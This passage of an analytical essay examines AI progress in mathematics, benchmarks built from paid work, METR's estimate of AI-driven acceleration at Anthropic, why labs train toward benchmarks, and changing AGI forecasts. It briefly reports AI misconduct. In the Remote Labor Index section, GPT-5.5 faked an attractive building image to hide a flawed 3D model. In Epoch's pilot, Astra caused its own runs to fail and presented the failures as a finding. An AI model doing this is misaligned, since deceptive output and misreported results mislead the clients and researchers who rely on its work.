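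Relying on Tier 4 scores also requires some trust in OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems. Even a legitimate solution may be less impressive than it looks. GPT-5.4 solved one Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

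### Problems nobody had solved

In August 2026, the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected 68 significant problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still open. Epoch AI turned them into a benchmark, which Burnham describes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. Each problem is written in Lean, a language that lets software check a proof. A model gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of these 68 problems (3%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, although it had solved almost all of Tier 4. A near-perfect score on hard problems with known answers is thus a poor guide to how often a model will solve open ones. However, the score was low partly because the list excluded every Erdős problem that an AI had already solved by August. People and AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68. The models that Epoch AI had evaluated by late October should not have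 learned those solutions in training, because none had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026.

OpenAI has had its greatest successes with problems it chose itself. In August it announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten major open problems, using tokens that would have cost customers about $2,000. One was whether non-sofic groups exist, a central question in group theory. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success.

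The October release gives a better idea of the success rate. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and on October 6 posted 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 of the problems, or about 9%. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day over a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof.

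Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recounts that an OpenAI system also solved a Millennium Prize problem that autumn, in 88 hours. The problem is one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

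Contamination can't explain these results, since no training data contained the proofs. Benchmark-targeted training can't explain them away either, because if labs' heavy training on mathematics leads to new theorems, the models have learned mathematics and not only how to pass tests. It is no longer reasonable to think that the rise in mathematics scores is mainly an artefact of gaming.

OpenAI published nothing on about nine in ten of the problems it tried in October, so the results don't show that a model will solve any given problem. They also don't show equal progress in other areas. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra has the highest score on Epoch AI's mathematics index, at 170, but trails Claude Fable 5.1 on the software index by 164 to 167.

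### How much of mathematics is proof?

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that automating proof would leave the deepest parts of mathematics untouched. He points out that machines took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and much of symbolic manipulation, such as solving equations, over the past 40 years. Proof is a further stage, and asking good questions and opening new fields go beyond it, as when mathematicians developed probability theory in the seventeenth century.

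Ord points out that a single line of a journal page can express more mathematical statements than there are particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would almost never reach an important one by trying them one by one. Mathematicians somehow find the important questions without generating most of the unimportant ones. Ord found very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this, partly because no good benchmark measures it. Without one, labs also have no automatic reward for training this skill.

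He goes further and suggests that finding the question can be half the work or more, because a yes/no question contains all the information in the resulting theorem except one bit, the answer. But this calculation measures the length of a statement, not the difficulty of settling it. By the same reasoning, the answer to the Riemann hypothesis contained only one bit, although mathematicians spent 167 years looking for it.

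Ord's main point still holds after the results of October and November, because those results answer questions that people had asked. Mathematicians are divided over how much it matters. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 of them in July. Many expected AI to complement their work and said that solving open problems serves only some of the aims of mathematics. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" very soon at what professional mathematicians currently do.

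Forecasts in either direction go out of date quickly. In January 2026, Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University was still telling audiences that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. By November, *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) described mathematicians' daily practice as disrupted.

Patel, who has since shortened his forecast for superintelligence, accepts that AI has made more progress in finding counterexamples than in developing new theories. He replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without any proven talent for asking questions, and that AI research needs this talent less than mathematics does, because a lab mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model better and can test that directly. This is a good argument about AI research, but most jobs don't have a proof checker or a training run that shows whether the work was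 right.

### Two benchmarks made from paid work

OpenAI built the GDPval benchmark from work tasks in 44 occupations. The model receives a task and the files it needs, can search the web, and produces a finished document. Professionals compare it with a human expert's version without knowing which is which. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, said on its podcast that GDPval was close to saturated. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026).

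The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses whole freelance projects. Its makers collected 240 of them from verified freelancers on the site Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Together the projects were worth about $144,000, or $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the version a professional delivered, and ask whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share that passes is the automation rate:

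| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports these scores. Fable 5 attempted only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to it. If it had failed all the remaining projects, its rate would still have been 14.6%.

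Some of the improvement came from the harness. For the three newest models, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent them back for repairs. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more. The jump from 4.17% to 16.1% therefore reflects more than better models. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is a fairer comparison because both had the same kind of harness, though their budgets still differed.

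The Center for AI Safety also tested an AI judge in place of its human evaluators. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high, which implies automatic scores of around 18% and 21%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model was flawed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it to notice this, which is the kind of work that AI agents do worst. An automatically scored version of this benchmark would have shown much more progress than clients would have seen.

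Epoch AI ran a smaller test on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The test no longer includes basic chart-making, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch has partly automated that step.

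### Epoch AI's debate about automation

Models do very well on GDPval, yet they haven't automated the occupations it covers. Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, disagreed on the podcast about how much to blame the benchmark for this discrepancy.

Adamczewski said that OpenAI had presented GDPval as a leading indicator of automation, but that it had failed to be one. Burnham answered that people had read too much into the name, which alludes to gross domestic product. GDPval's tasks are self-contained. The model gets the documents it needs and only has to write another one, whereas an employee has to find out what is needed and from whom. Burnham, crediting Florian Brand with the analogy, compared the tasks to fixing a bug or adding a small feature. AI systems that do this well have changed how programmers spend their days without replacing the profession.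 The high scores were accurate if taken literally, because in Burnham's experience models had become much better at writing reports that would take him less than a day.

Adamczewski still saw a systematic gap between scores and real-world effects, and said that it had surprised him too. In 2020, he would have expected AI that could answer GPQA's science questions to have far larger economic effects than models had when they were scoring about 50%. He suspects that long, real projects contain something very hard to fit into a benchmark, and that forecasters will keep being surprised.

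Burnham countered that the effects were not small. Investors and customers had put enormous sums into AI, and he thought GPT-4's command of language would have been valuable for years even if progress had stopped there. This fairly corrects the idea that benchmark gains had no consequences, but investment reflects expectations of AI as well as its current abilities.

The two positions are compatible. Burnham is right that a score is evidence about tasks like those in the test. Adamczewski gives better advice to forecasters, who have to generalise and should learn from a record of predictions that were too high. But that record doesn't show how large the discount should be, or that it will stay constant as tests become more realistic.

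### What happens when people use AI

Studies of programmers show a similar gap between activity and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. MIT Sloan described the research in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026).

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But when managers demand more output and count pull requests, developers have a reason to split their work into smaller ones, as Goodhart's law would predict. A low reversal rate wouldn't reveal that, or changes that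 worked but that nobody needed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Between mid-August and the end of October 2026, METR had staff working inside Anthropic, whose combined time came to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

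This estimate is based mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The best-known field study of AI's effect on research measures its outcome with a benchmark index. If Anthropic had started training harder toward benchmarks in late 2025, the index would have risen faster even if the models' wider abilities had not. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. METR offers two possible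 explanations: Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is only a correction.

METR's finding about the cause of the acceleration is more useful evidence of what AI does in practice. METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training computation, and guesses that AI use accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, that estimate implies it would have risen by about a fifth without AI. Outsiders can't check the estimate well because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that removing it made METR's work harder to check,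 but said revealing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster too.

At Anthropic, too, the effect looks smaller when the measure is closer to the final result. Staff using its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regarded such informal polls as very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size and question framing. Engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The index was rising about twice as fast.

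### Explaining the gap

In the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's test of models on its own work, any failure must come from the model or its harness, because reluctant managers and overloaded colleagues play no part. These tests are therefore the best evidence that some abilities are missing. The weaknesses include operating professional software, judging how something looks and noticing that an experiment has gone wrong.

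Models can sometimes complete long tasks, and a precise specification seems to help them more than a short task does. In MirrorCode, a benchmark Adamczewski developed, a model has to recreate a program from its documentation and a working copy, without the source code. Models have recreated one whose original has about 16,000 lines, which he guesses would take an unaided engineer several weeks. 新智元 reported that the usual pattern, in which tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, does not hold on the Remote Labor Index.

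In programming, even this weakness is shrinking. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic produced this figure using its own tasks, but the gain suggests that vague instructions are not a permanent barrier.

A model that can do a task may still do it too unreliably to save time. Suppose a job takes a person H hours, checking the AI's version takes c hours, and the AI's version is acceptable with probability p. If the person has to start again whenever it isn't, delegating the job takes on average

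c + (1 − p)H

hours. It saves time only if p is greater than c/H. For a ten-hour job that takes two hours to check, the break-even point is 20%. At Fable 5's rate of 16.1% on freelance projects, delegation would take about 10.4 hours, slightly longer than doing the job by hand. At 50% it would take seven. A rejected draft is often partly usable, which lowers the break-even point, but the calculation shows why a model can improve several-fold on a benchmark before its users save any time at all.

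Slow adoption probably explains part of the gap in the wider economy, where companies have to reorganise work before they benefit. It is a poor explanation for the results at Anthropic or at the company that ordered its developers to use AI. Usage can also grow very fast once a tool is good enough. Patel cites OpenAI figures showing that the top tenth of AI users among its researchers increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer of 2026 to over $7,000 a day by the end of August.

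The figures for software releases are easiest to explain by bottlenecks elsewhere in the work. Suppose coding takes a share s of the time behind a release, and AI makes it k times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

The 180% rise in coding activity would lead to a 30% rise in releases if it meant that coding was 2.8 times as fast, and if coding had made up about 36% of the work. The rest of the work might be deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing it. This is only an illustration, because 180% was the largest increase in the study and more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster coding. Some of the extra code may also have been of little use.

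On these assumptions, even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only 56%. But if AI also halved the time for everything else, releases would rise by more than 120%. The effect of better models on output can therefore stay small while they improve only one part of a job, then grow quickly when they start to help with the rest.

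## Why do labs invest in benchmark results, and what does that imply about AGI?

AI companies spend heavily on training that raises benchmark scores, although the people who use their models see smaller gains. There are four main explanations for this spending, and each has a different implication for AGI:

| Purpose of the spending | What it predicts | What it would imply about AGI |
|---|---|---|
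| Publicity | Companies advertise the tests that flatter their models | Nothing, since good publicity is useful whether AGI is near or far |
| A guide for researchers | Companies also run tests they never publish, and protect them from leaks | Little, unless the tests measure general ability |
| A route to general ability | Models that practise more kinds of task learn unfamiliar ones faster | More of the same training might be enough |
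| A substitute for learning on the job | Models improve mainly at what they practise, so companies keep buying new tasks | AGI requires an ability that models lack |

All four can be true at once. A programming test might guide a team's experiments in March, and the model's score on it might appear in an advertisement in June. The practice tasks the team bought in between might teach the model some general methods, along with narrow skills it couldn't have learned on the job.

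### Scores as publicity

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected all 231 benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned when they released 139 models in 2025. They read press releases and company blogs and left out technical reports, because they wanted to know what companies tell the public.

Developers mostly reported different tests from their rivals, although a company that wanted customers to compare models would report the same ones. Only one developer reported a score for 146 of the benchmarks (63.2%), and 89 (38.5%) had scores for only one model. Even the most common test, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, was included in fewer than half of the announcements.

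Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench's creators present it as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of announcements described it that way. Some called it a test of reasoning, and xAI changed its label from coding to "cost-efficient intelligence".

Some of this variety has innocent explanations. The sample includes models that generate pictures, sound or video, which need different tests from chatbots. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025, so rivals had little time to adopt them. Developers' use of their own benchmarks is harder to excuse. Baack and colleagues counted 36 that a developer had fully or partly created and then used to advertise its own models.

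The researchers also argue that criticism of a benchmark hardly affects its popularity. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the exam came after that report. But chemistry and biology make up only about 18% of the exam, so these faults affect roughly 5% of it, and a developer who knew about them could still reasonably report a score.

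Nearly three-quarters of the releases featured at least one of five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Baack and colleagues read the papers that introduced these tests and found that several emphasized progress toward AGI more than construct validity. MMMU and MMLU-Pro were designed to track progress toward "Expert AGI", a level at which an AI matches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The framework that defines this level doesn't specify which tasks count or how to measure them. The tests' questions also lean toward science and mathematics, and mathematics alone makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam.

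Two other benchmark papers made more modest claims. GPQA offered difficult questions for experiments on how people can supervise an AI whose answers even experts struggle to check. Humanity's Last Exam warned that a high score would not by itself suggest AGI.

Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements work as "flexible narrative devices", and that companies imply, by choosing these tests, that their models are getting closer to replacing human workers. The figures support the first conclusion well, but the second is more speculative because the AGI language comes from the benchmark papers, which few readers of a press release will have seen. A company may also report GPQA simply because everyone else does.

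Readers can draw the same inference even if the company doesn't suggest it. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist whose team evaluates AI agents, said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the public tends to misread rising benchmark scores as a sign that agents will soon take everyone's jobs.

If labs invested in benchmark results only for publicity, their spending would not be evidence of when AGI will arrive, because a company one year from AGI and a company thirty years from it would both want a high score when they launched a model.

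### Scores as a guide for researchers

Labs also use test results to decide how to train the next model. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described this in November 2025 in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Researchers have few choices in pre-training, where a lab uses all the data it can get, but in reinforcement learning they have to decide which tasks the model will practise. Sutskever said they want the model to look good on the tests when it comes out, so they ask what training would help, though he thought they did this "inadvertently".

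Sutskever tried to explain why models did so well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. If training tasks come from the tests, and models generalise poorly from those tasks, scores will rise faster than usefulness.

Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Patel expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like the first student, only more so.

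The comparison illustrates why equal scores can mean different things when one model has had far more practice. It doesn't show that practice is harmful. Someone who does very well after a hundredth of the practice probably has more talent, and the talent is what helps them later.

Sutskever was partly repeating what he had heard about other companies, and he also suggested that reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused. Other evidence supports his account. Anna Rogers's *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* describes a trend called data ablations, in which developers select training data to improve a model's results on benchmarks chosen in advance. For instance, a team might train several small models on different mixtures of text and keep the mixture whose model scores best. Rogers considers this normal engineering, since finding data that resembles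 the test is usually the most effective way to make a model work.

A lab that uses a test to guide its decisions has a reason to keep the answers out of training, because after a leak it can no longer tell which of its experiments worked. A lab interested only in publicity would worry only about being found out. After Cursor's own code leaked into training, the company worked to repair its in-house test. One would expect this of a company that needed the test for its own decisions, though Cursor had also advertised its scores on it.

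Patel saw two possible responses to the problem Sutskever described. A lab could train a model on more kinds of tasks, so that a model trained for programming contests would also learn to build good applications and exercise judgement. Or it could look for a way to make training on one task improve performance on others. By 2026, labs were betting that training on enough varied tasks would both teach a wider range of skills and improve performance on tasks outside the training.

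### The bet on checkable tasks

Patel described this bet in June 2026 in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Labs train models on millions of automatically checked tasks across thousands of varied RL environments. They are betting that succeeding at so many tasks requires a model to learn general methods, such as how to recover from errors and make progress on a vague assignment for weeks. The model could then use those methods in work it has never practised, and learn the details on the job from documents and corrections.

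If this works, two apparent weaknesses of language models might not matter much. One is that they need enormous amounts of data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, also from June 2026, Patel estimated that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At 100 trillion tokens, the ratio is about 500,000 to one. But a lab can spread the one-time cost of training over billions of user sessions.

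Making models larger would not close that gap. Patel's argument uses a formula from a 2022 DeepMind study of a model called Chinchilla, which predicts a model's error at guessing the next piece of text:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. When a developer divides its computation between N and D as efficiently as possible, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. An infinitely large model would make A/N^α vanish, so it could reach the same error with less data, by a factor of

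(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the study's values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the factor is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. This is tiny compared with a ratio of 500,000. However, the formula describes pre-training, and supporters of the bet care more about how quickly a trained model learns within a session. Patel accepts that this has been improving.

The other weakness is that a model loses what it learned in a session when the session ends. Supporters reply that one session could eventually be long enough to hold the first six months of a job. Older designs would need a great deal of memory for that. Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes per token, so an hour of video, which is about a million tokens, would take about 320 gigabytes. Newer designs can compress what they store.

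Patel's main doubt concerns tasks that a lab can't repeat at scale. An automatic checker is not enough, he argues, because reinforcement learning needs a great many attempts from the same starting point to reveal which actions led to success. He calls tasks that allow this "grindable":

| Task | Can someone check the result? | Can a lab repeat it thousands of times? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a feature to a program | Yes, in minutes | Yes, with identical copies of the code |
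| Ordering from a shopping site | Yes, in minutes | Only on a copy of the site |
| Winning a court case | Yes, after months or years | No |

Patel thinks this helps explain why models had improved more slowly at operating a computer than at programming, although both are easy to check. A thousand agents can't all practise buying things on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. He acknowledges other causes, including a shortage of good visual data in pre-training. He also expects being blocked to matter less once models are good enough at programming to build convincing copies of websites to practise on, although nobody can build a copy of an election or of a company's first ten years.

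This limit prevents labs from training directly on such tasks, but skills learned elsewhere might still carry over to them, and the labs are betting that they will. Patel called this an open empirical question. His only evidence against the bet was a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models trained on short contexts may get worse when users give them long ones. Patel admitted he might be reading too much into the remark, and he probably was, because handling more text is a different problem from learning a new kind of work.

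The results on other benchmarks are mixed. Skill in Python barely transferred to strange programming languages, but training on mathematics has led to new proofs. A developer could test the bet more directly by training copies of one model with equal computation but different numbers of environments, say 10, 100 and 1,000, then giving each copy an unfamiliar job and counting the corrections it needed before it could do the work. If the copies trained in more environments needed steadily fewer corrections, they would be learning how to learn.

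### Patel's dilemma

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, published six months earlier on December 2, 2025, Patel argued that the spending on practice tasks was a reason to doubt that AGI was close. He quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, whose *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributed gains on benchmarks partly to the "billions of dollars spent paying PhDs, MDs, and other experts" to write questions and example answers for the exact abilities the benchmarks test.

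Patel's argument has the form of a dilemma:

1. Either models will soon be able to learn on the job, directing their own learning, or they will not.
2. If they will, training them in each skill beforehand is pointless.
3. If they will not, AGI is not imminent.
4. So either this training is pointless or AGI is not imminent.

Patel aimed this argument at people who were enthusiastic about the training and also expected AGI within a few years. The argument doesn't by itself show that AGI is far away, because the labs could be wasting their money. To reach that conclusion, Patel relied on the labs' behavior. He reasoned that they would not be teaching models to make slides or use Excel unless they expected models to remain poor at generalising and at learning on the job.

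Patel supported the third premise with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a standard problem and that a lab could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and workers learn countless small skills like this one every year. Building a separate training program for each skill would cost more than it was worth, so a system that needs such programs could not replace the biologist.

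The premise also depends on what AGI means. It is nearly true by definition if AGI must be able to learn new kinds of work, but not if AGI is defined economically, as OpenAI defines it, because a lab could in principle meet that definition one occupation at a time. The macrophage example is a good argument that this would be far harder than it sounds.

### Why a lab might buy the training anyway

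The second premise is easier to dispute, because a lab could have several good reasons to train skills beforehand even if it expected models to learn on the job soon.

Teaching a common skill once costs less than having every customer's copy of a model learn it separately. Suppose a lab pays $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a program like Slack, and a model that could learn on the job would need $5 of computing per customer to learn the program. Ignoring the cost of the training run, the replica pays for itself at 60,000 customers. Patel accepted this for common tools such as web browsers, and expected copies' ability to share knowledge to be one of AGI's great advantages, but he replied that people underestimate how much of a job depends on skills specific to one company. For the biologist's slides, there is only one customer, so learning on the job is far cheaper. Both points are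 sound, so training beforehand would still be worthwhile for common skills even if models could learn on the job.

Labs also earn money from these skills now. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argued this well. He noted that accountants and analysts do many of the same tasks, that a lab can train for common tasks, and that the labs' rising revenue suggests customers value the result, however inefficient the training was. In December 2025, he had used revenue to argue that AGI had not arrived. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the labs' revenue four orders of magnitude lower. He rejected slow adoption as the explanation because companies would find a truly humanlike AI easier to take on than a new employee. His December argument is strong, but it gives a lab no reason to turn down profitable work while it tries to build AGI.

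A lab that isn't sure when models will learn on the job may buy environments as a hedge. Suppose $100 million of environments would earn $300 million if models can't learn on the job within two years, and $50 million if they can. If p is the probability that they can, the purchase breaks even when

300(1 − p) + 50p = 100,

which gives p = 0.8. A lab that thought learning on the job was 70% likely within two years would still make the purchase, so outsiders who took it as a sign of pessimism would be wrong.

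Patel didn't discuss hedging, but one of his forecasts strengthens the case for it. He expected learning on the job to improve gradually, with labs releasing an early version in 2026 and reaching human level five to ten years later. If so, practice would lose its value slowly rather than all at once.

The most ambitious reply is that labs need this training to build an automated AI researcher, and that millions of copies of it could then work out how to make models learn from experience. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the "AI 2027" scenario, had made a similar argument in response to Patel's June 2025 essay, in an exchange quoted in Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Kokotajlo expected superhuman programmers to speed up research so much that an advance that seemed due in 2032 would come within a year of their arrival. He gave even odds that models would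 learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, while Patel gave even odds by 2032.

Patel found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century. He compared the plan to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. He added that an automated researcher wouldn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so the labs must have had something else in mind. The money that slides bring in easily explains why labs work on them. The objection about learning was much stronger in 2025, but it assumes that a system has to learn like a child to discover how to build one that does. Much of AI research consists of trying changes and measuring the results, and a model might become very good at that through practice alone.

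Given these replies, the dilemma does not prove that AGI is distant. The labs' heavy spending on practice still suggests that models were poor at learning without it at the time, but it does not show how long that will last.

### How far away is learning on the job?

Models already learn within a session, for example by picking up a writer's style from a few corrected paragraphs, but they have no way to move what they learned into their permanent knowledge. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to amnesia and suggests that recent research may soon provide a way. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts Patel and Sutskever, who saw this limitation as a major obstacle, with Amodei, who sounded more optimistic in August 2025.

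The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thought that Patel had exaggerated the difference between people and models. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. Models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but he saw these as differences of degree and thought models were improving at both. He also thought that something other than learning on the job limited models at many tasks. At programming, for instance, they fell short of people who had only three hours, too little time to learn much on the job.

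By June 2026, Patel was describing ways that models might learn from their work. The most developed is on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, a model with the whole history in its context makes better predictions than a fresh copy would. The developer trains the fresh copy to match those predictions, which transfers what was learned in the session without making the copy memorise a transcript. This method needs no automatic checker, so a model could learn from work that is hard to score.

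Patel imagined that by the end of 2027 a model might work alongside a user for a week and learn permanently from the experience if the user approved of the result. In this scenario, practice on checkable tasks makes a model competent enough to start work, and it learns the rest on the job. This explains the training more convincingly than either side of his dilemma, since it makes practice useful but not sufficient.

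Getting enough data remains difficult. Cursor's autocomplete already learns from its users, but it draws on more than 400 million requests a day for the single task of learning which edits programmers accept. A single office produces far less data about how its own work is done.

### Patel's change of forecast

In December 2025, Patel expected AGI in the next decade or two. On November 13, 2026, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

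Three kinds of evidence had changed Patel's mind over the previous three months. METR had concluded that Anthropic's progress had probably sped up. The labs had published figures on their own use of AI. Anthropic, for example, said that by August Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. AI had also solved famous problems in mathematics, which Patel took as a preview of what would happen in AI research.

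He argued that AI research also rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. His example was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which appeared in 2017. According to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, someone could have invented it two years earlier, and many researchers had already recognised the value of attention, its central technique. A system that kept trying many combinations of known ideas might have found the transformer sooner.

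Patel kept more of his earlier view than the new dates suggest. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that AI was still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem but couldn't be his video editor. Set beside the December essay, his position looks like this:

| Claim | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
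| Models lack basic human abilities to learn | Yes | Yes |
| This makes them much less useful at work | Yes | Yes |
| AI researchers with this weakness could still work out how to fix it | Very implausible | Likely |
| AI that can do what human experts do | In a decade or two | By 2030 |

He had therefore dropped the third premise of the dilemma, that AGI can't be imminent if models won't soon learn on the job. He now expected narrow progress in AI research to bring as much improvement in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and to produce systems that learn as people do.

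Cindy Wu objected that Patel had skipped the hardest step, which is to define a metric that an AI can't game before having it improve that metric. Wu considered this most of the work of building AGI. Patel replied that good metrics already exist, such as a model's error at predicting text it has never seen, the number of open mathematical problems it can solve, and how fast it masters a new video game. He also pointed out that useful advances tend to help in many areas. For example, researchers created the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

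The metrics differ in how well they address Wu's argument. A model can't fake a proof of an open problem, but it can become very good at proofs without becoming good at anything else. A new video game tests learning only while it is new. If a lab wanted its model to learn games quickly, it could train the model on thousands of them, and the model might learn what games have in common without getting any better at learning an office job. Patel's point about the transformer is stronger, because gaming is unlikely to produce an advance that helps with many tasks nobody was targeting.

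Other people moved their forecasts at about the same time. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and that METR's assessment was the project's biggest single reason. Patel also relied on METR's estimate, so his agreement with the project is weaker evidence than it looks. If the benchmark index behind that estimate overstated Anthropic's progress, both forecasts would be too early.

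Lambert (2026) disagreed with them in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He predicted that models would be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of AI chips. He expected this to make experiments much easier without making the resulting models dramatically different in nature. If he is right, an automated researcher might produce better versions of today's models and still not discover how to make them learn on the job.

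Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a longer forecast for a different reason. He and Kokotajlo discussed it in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 27, 2026). Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that AI would surpass human experts in an intelligence explosion before 2029. Erdil put the chance at 10–20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. They disagreed mainly about whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Each improvement would have to make research efficient enough to produce the next one, and Erdil didn't think there was enough evidence to be confident of that.

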